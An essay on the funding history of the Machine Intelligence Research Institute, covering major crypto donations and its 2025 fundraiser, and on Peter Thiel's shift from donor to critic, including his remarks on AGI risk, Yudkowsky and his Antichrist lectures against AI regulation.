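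Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, has given MIRI $5,411,216. His largest known gift was 1,050 ether in May 2021, worth $4,378,159. Thiel was indirectly connected to this money because Buterin had been a Thiel Fellow. The foundation's 2014 tax return lists both its last grant to MIRI and a $29,167 fellowship payment to Buterin.

Open Philanthropy and Buterin have together given $21.3 million, more than six times the combined direct totals of Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation. MIRI ranks an anonymous Ethereum investor first among its largest donors, ahead of Open Philanthropy, but the list of amounts omits this donor. This is presumably the person who gave $15,592,829 worth of the cryptocurrency MKR in May 2021. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it a year until 2024 and the rest from 2025.

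By then MIRI needed public campaigns much less. It had raised $2.5 million in its 2017 fundraiser, when cryptocurrency prices were high, but only about $950,000 in 2018 and $600,000 in 2019. In its review of the 2019 campaign, MIRI suggested that lower cryptocurrency prices were partly to blame. It also mentioned its 2018 decision to keep most of its research private, which made the work harder for donors to assess. MIRI held no formal fundraiser for the next five years.

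### The match of 2025

When MIRI asked the public for money again in December 2025, it was for a different kind of work. In 2024 it had begun trying to persuade governments and the public that the major powers should halt the development of the most advanced AI. It had also set up a team to study the technical side of AI regulation, and the researchers who worked on the mathematical foundations of agents had left to continue that work independently.

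The campaign again used a match, this time of up to $1.6 million from SFF. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), other donors gave $1,802,437, which used up the match and brought the total to $3,402,437. About $202,000 of their giving went unmatched. More than two thirds of the donations arrived on or after 25 December, and MIRI thought many donors had given at the end to secure the full match. Year-end giving is common, however, so the match may not have been the main reason.

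About 350 people contributed. The 155 who had given before provided 62% of the money, and 195 new donors provided the rest. MIRI therefore kept many of its supporters through the change to policy work, though it did not reach its $6 million target.

Part of SFF's $1.6 million probably came from Tallinn. In 2011 he had preferred tools to awareness, but now a fund that distributed his money was matching gifts to an organisation that mainly raised awareness. SFF's advisers may have made that choice without him, though it fit his other work. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

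Two private gifts in early 2026 were larger than any the public campaign had received from an individual. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to reach the $6 million target. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, then gave $10 million, about six times the Thiel Foundation's total giving.

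## How and why Thiel distanced himself

Peter Thiel never announced that he had stopped funding the institute. His last known gift dates from 2014, and he seems to have first criticised its circle in public in November 2021. The seven-year gap suggests that his reasons for criticising it were different from his reasons for ending his donations.

### A distant danger

In September 2014 Thiel published *Zero to One*, a book about starting companies. After a lecture based on it, someone asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk, his former colleague at PayPal. The forum post *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* contains his answer. He described himself as "super pro-technology" but compared the arrival of AGI to aliens landing on earth, when people would first ask whether the aliens were friendly, not what they meant for the economy. Thiel thought AGI was probably the one technology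 worth worrying about, because nobody had any idea how to make it friendly. He worried less than Musk only because he did not expect it soon.

Thiel was describing the problem the institute had worked on since 2001, in much the same words it used. His answer also contains a reason to stop funding that work. If AGI is many decades away, a donor can leave the problem to later researchers with better tools, as Holden Karnofsky had argued to Jaan Tallinn in 2011. One objection to the forum post was that people often confuse how dangerous AGI would be with how soon it will come. Thiel had not confused them, since he thought AGI was both dangerous and distant.

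### Complaints from someone who agreed

Thiel said at COSM, a technology conference, in November 2021 that he doubted an AGI would be friendly, according to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*. He argued that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so programmers would have to search an enormous space to find a friendly one. He compared this to fine-tuning in cosmology, the observation that life seems to require physical constants within a narrow range. People exist, so that lucky result has already happened, whatever its explanation. With AGI the luck would have to come in the future, and Thiel thought "the odds are massively against us".

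Eliezer Yudkowsky could have accepted nearly all of this. But Thiel then complained about people he had been talking to for twenty years. They had once looked forward to the Singularity, he said, but now they talked about existential risks (threats to human survival) and only wanted to slow down: "They don't want anything to happen."

Thiel expected AGI to turn out badly but also objected to people who would rather not have it, which seems odd. His doubts about timing may explain this. He said that he couldn't judge whether AGI would arrive at all, and that a nearer danger was much simpler AI that governments and companies could use to watch everyone. Mind Matters inferred that he was not betting on AGI, but this overlooks his investment in DeepMind.

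A few weeks later, Thiel said more explicitly which side he was on in *Make Ticker Tape Parades Great Again*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded on 7 December 2021. He argued that people found it hard to celebrate the new Covid vaccines because similar science could produce dangerous viruses. When the interviewer suggested that every advance was now double-edged, Thiel agreed but did not think this was a reason to stop. He was, according to the transcript, "still on the accelerationist camp", the side that wants technology to move faster.

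### Where "building an AGI" comes from

Later accounts often say that Thiel believed the institute was "building an AGI". The phrase probably comes from "The End of the Future", a talk he gave at a Stanford conference on academic freedom in November 2022. *Videos from the Stanford academic freedom conference* (2022), a blog post announcing the recordings, described the talk as a new twist on Thiel's ideas about stagnation.

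Thiel told the audience that the Singularity Institute had seen itself as building an AGI, which would be the most important technology in history. He immediately added that it had wanted to make sure the AGI was friendly to humans. The short version of the remark omits this addition, which makes him look more mistaken than he was.

Thiel said he realised around 2015 that the institute's people no longer seemed to be working very hard on AGI and had become more pessimistic. He compared what was left to a camp at Burning Man, an arts festival in the Nevada desert. He thought they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites, or opponents of new technology, in fifteen years.

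Thiel reused much of this talk at the Oxford Union, a student debating society, in January 2023. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes a transcript of the passage. This time he described the institute as "accelerationist utopian", and said it had wanted faster progress and thought people should "be a little bit careful". He again dated his disappointment to 2015. He said an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky, proposing a strategy of "Death with Dignity", had finally confirmed his suspicion.

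### What Thiel remembered and what the institute wrote

Thiel's description fits the institute as it was in 2000 much better than as it was when he began to fund it. By the time he first matched donations, Friendly AI had been its stated purpose for several years, and the 2007 appeal, which he backed, mentioned the risk as well as the opportunity.

Thiel was also wrong to suggest that the institute had once worked hard on building an AGI and then eased off. By the time he first donated, Yudkowsky had already put off writing one. The institute was only briefly interested in OpenCog, the closest it came to building an AGI while Thiel was a donor.

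Thiel told the Stanford audience that anyone who built a superhuman AGI could never know whether it was aligned, that is, whether its goals matched what people want. He called this a very deep problem that people had avoided for about twenty years, although the institute had worked on it for most of that time, partly with his money.

His memory of the mood is more accurate. The institute's early publications emphasised what a Friendly AI could do for humanity, and its Summits presented the Singularity to people who were mostly excited about it. Someone who attended the Summits but skipped the technical papers could easily have remembered the institute as wanting progress with some precautions. Thiel told the Stanford audience that he had been involved only "peripherally". The word is odd for someone who co-founded the Summit and sat on the institute's board of advisers, but it may describe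 how closely he had followed the research.

### Yudkowsky's side

The 2022 post was bleak, as Thiel reported. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and would not even try very hard. But he did not recommend giving up. He defined dignity by the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, its dignity is

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Raising *p* from 1% to 2% adds about one unit, and so does raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%. People who followed this strategy would still spend their time trying to improve the odds. Yudkowsky also warned them against desperate or unethical schemes that could work only if everything went right. His advice was almost the opposite of what Thiel described to his Stanford audience. Thiel said the institute's advice amounted to handing out poison, as the leader of the People's Temple cult had done at Jonestown in 1978.

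Yudkowsky had published the post on April Fools' Day. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is a joke, and he replies that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might have to say if matters became that desperate. His other writing from that year is just as gloomy, so Thiel was probably right to take the pessimism seriously.

In its appeal for the 2025 campaign, MIRI (2025) wrote that from 2000 to about 2022 it had mainly done technical research, so that people could build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It then turned to "raising an alarm". On this account, the institute was still trying to make safe AGI possible in 2015, when Thiel thought it had lost interest, and changed course about seven years later. The summary leaves out the institute's early haste.

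"Luddite" is a poor description of Yudkowsky even now, because he wants to stop one technology and still hopes that people will learn to enhance human intelligence, a transhumanist project he favoured in 2002. In an Atlantic passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, he called for an international treaty to end the race for superintelligence, "reining in all the companies simultaneously". He argued that current methods give no one enough control over how a very intelligent AI would turn out.

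### From Burning Man to the Antichrist

At Oxford, Thiel had made the institute sound escapist and rather harmless, but by November 2023 he thought it had too much influence. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* that Thiel sat beside Sam Altman at a dinner that month and warned him that Yudkowsky had convinced half of OpenAI's staff of his views. Thiel had warned Altman about effective altruism before. Members of that movement try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. Thiel had spoken at its first summit in 2013.

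OpenAI's board dismissed Altman a few days after the dinner and reinstated him within a week. Some board members had ties to effective altruism, but the board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Thiel was right about the staff, most of whom threatened to resign unless Altman returned.

*Thiel on AI & Racing with China* partially transcribes Thiel's August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, in which he conceded that the frightening story about AI was more compelling than the hopeful one and that the effective altruists were winning the arguments.

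In June 2025 Thiel explained his alternative in an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), a critical blog post, quotes the opening, in which Douthat returned to Thiel's old argument that technology had stagnated. Thiel went on to connect stagnation with politics. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes his remark that people's default solution to every existential risk is "one-world governance". Thiel feared that the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who opposes Christ and rules the world before its end, would take power this way. According to The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, he expected the Antichrist to do so by talking "nonstop" about Armageddon and existential risk.

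The post *EA as Antichrist* tries to explain this view without judging it. The argument it presents is that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and that AI is the only promising way to escape stagnation, so people should accept more risk from AI than its critics want.

Thiel gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco that autumn. The Washington Post obtained recordings, and Gizmodo quotes the opening talk of 15 September. Thiel said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist, but now he would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. According to The Week's *Religion*, Thiel argued that such activists could help create a world government, which the Antichrist would then use to control humanity.

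According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel cast climate activists and AI safety researchers as "legionnaires" who serve the Antichrist without knowing it, so he was not quite calling Yudkowsky the Antichrist. Thiel had by then published two essays on the subject in the religious journal First Things. The second, written with Sam Wolfe, draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted and popular humanitarian who promises peace.

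Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel, at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" because the pope had called for AI regulation. In Nashville that autumn, he told a closed audience that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many people working on AI, according to Tuddenham (2026) in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*.

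By then his opponents included the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, who had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, was now chief executive of Anthropic. Tuddenham reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Altman and Musk supported the proposal.

### Comparing two dangers

Without the theology, Thiel's argument compares two ways to lose the future. Suppose a treaty restricting AI lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *d* and raises the probability of a lasting world tyranny by *t*. If the catastrophe would do harm *C* and the tyranny harm *T*, the treaty is worth having only if

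*d* × *C* > *t* × *T*.

Thiel has mostly argued that *t* is large. At Stanford and Oxford he cited *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how the world might survive if a future invention made mass destruction easy. The options Bostrom examined included restricting technology, highly effective preventive policing and global governance. Thiel presented these as a programme, although Bostrom was exploring them and also discussed their dangers. *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a generally friendly forum post, complained that Thiel had grossly misquoted the paper and had offered no direct argument against the risk from AI.

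Such an argument would have to show that *d* is small. Thiel's 2021 remarks about the odds against a friendly AGI suggest that it is large, unless AGI is far off or impossible, or a treaty would not work. The argument therefore depends largely on his doubts about timing. Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI soon, so he thinks *d* is large and will accept more political risk to obtain it.

Thiel's fear that controlling AI would lead to a world government has some basis. A treaty on AI would need enforcement, and in a 2023 essay for Time Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. But states have limited nuclear weapons by treaty for decades without forming a world government, so Thiel would have to explain why AI is different. He could answer that governments would have to watch many more people, because computers are far more common than uranium.

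### Why the gifts stopped

Thiel has not said why he stopped giving, but he recalls noticing around 2015 that the institute was no longer pushing AGI, which comes close to an explanation. His gifts had ended by then. This order is plausible, since he gave roughly once a year and could have decided not to renew before he noticed the change. The explanation is less convincing because he helped pay for the first year of the mathematical research.

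His choice of projects at the time fits his memory. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped to build AGI and share the benefits, and it named him among its backers. Its founders also talked about safety, so he may still have cared about the risk, but he was now supporting people who wrote software.

Thiel's belief that AGI was far off is the reason best supported by the timing of the evidence. He gave his answer about the aliens around the time of his last gift, before he had any quarrel with the institute to justify. Another possible reason is that the field was no longer neglected. Thiel had told Reason magazine in 2007 that he looked for causes other funders ignored, and in January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. No statement by Thiel directly supports this explanation.

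Thiel seems to have known that the institute wanted a *Friendly* AGI, but to have expected it to build one while working on friendliness, and not to have noticed that Yudkowsky had put off building it indefinitely. This is more believable than the broader claim that he had misread the institute from the start, because his 2007 remarks about keeping technology positive and his answer in 2014 both show that he understood the problem of making an AI friendly.

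### Why the criticism came later

Critics usually point to Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, depends on government contracts and light regulation. In December 2024 he promoted Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI, claiming that the biggest risk with AI was failing to go big enough. Lichtenberg objects that the theology ends the discussion, since nobody can negotiate about a regulation that serves the Antichrist, but does not conclude that the theology is insincere.

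Thiel's financial interests may explain how hard he now fights regulation, but they don't explain his original break with the institute, because he continued to fund it for several years after investing in DeepMind in 2010.

His political alliances changed more visibly. The Nation (2025) describes his support for Donald Trump in 2016 as a gamble that a shock would end the long stagnation. He had made his last gift before then, so this support cannot have caused him to stop funding the institute, but it gave him new allies who disliked regulation and international institutions. The fear behind the lectures dates back to at least 2007, when he told Reason that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban on dangerous technologies.

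The institute changed more than Thiel did on this point. While it planned to build a Friendly AI itself, it did not need governments to stop anyone. Once Yudkowsky lost hope in that plan and asked for a treaty, the institute was recommending the remedy Thiel had feared most for at least fifteen years. This explains his lectures of 2025 and 2026 well, but it explains his complaint of November 2021 less well, because that came before the post about dignity and more than two years before the institute began to campaign for a halt. In 2021 he was probably reacting to growing pessimism among people he knew.

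### Tallinn's opposite course

Jaan Tallinn saw the same change of mood and went along with it. In 2023, he supported the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development.

Tallinn did this while owning parts of AI companies. He was an early backer of OpenAI, Kahn reported, and in 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic. He also held just under 9% of Faculty, a London company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. In 2018 and 2020 he donated cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 in total to Faculty for research on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable. He told Kahn that tools for understanding today's systems, for example in medicine, might also make it safer to use a machine more intelligent than its makers.

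A stake in AI companies therefore does not by itself turn someone against regulation. Tallinn had donated because he feared AI, and faster progress made that danger more urgent. Since about 2009, Thiel had worried more about stagnation, so he saw it as dangerous that the people both men had funded increasingly wanted to slow AI down.
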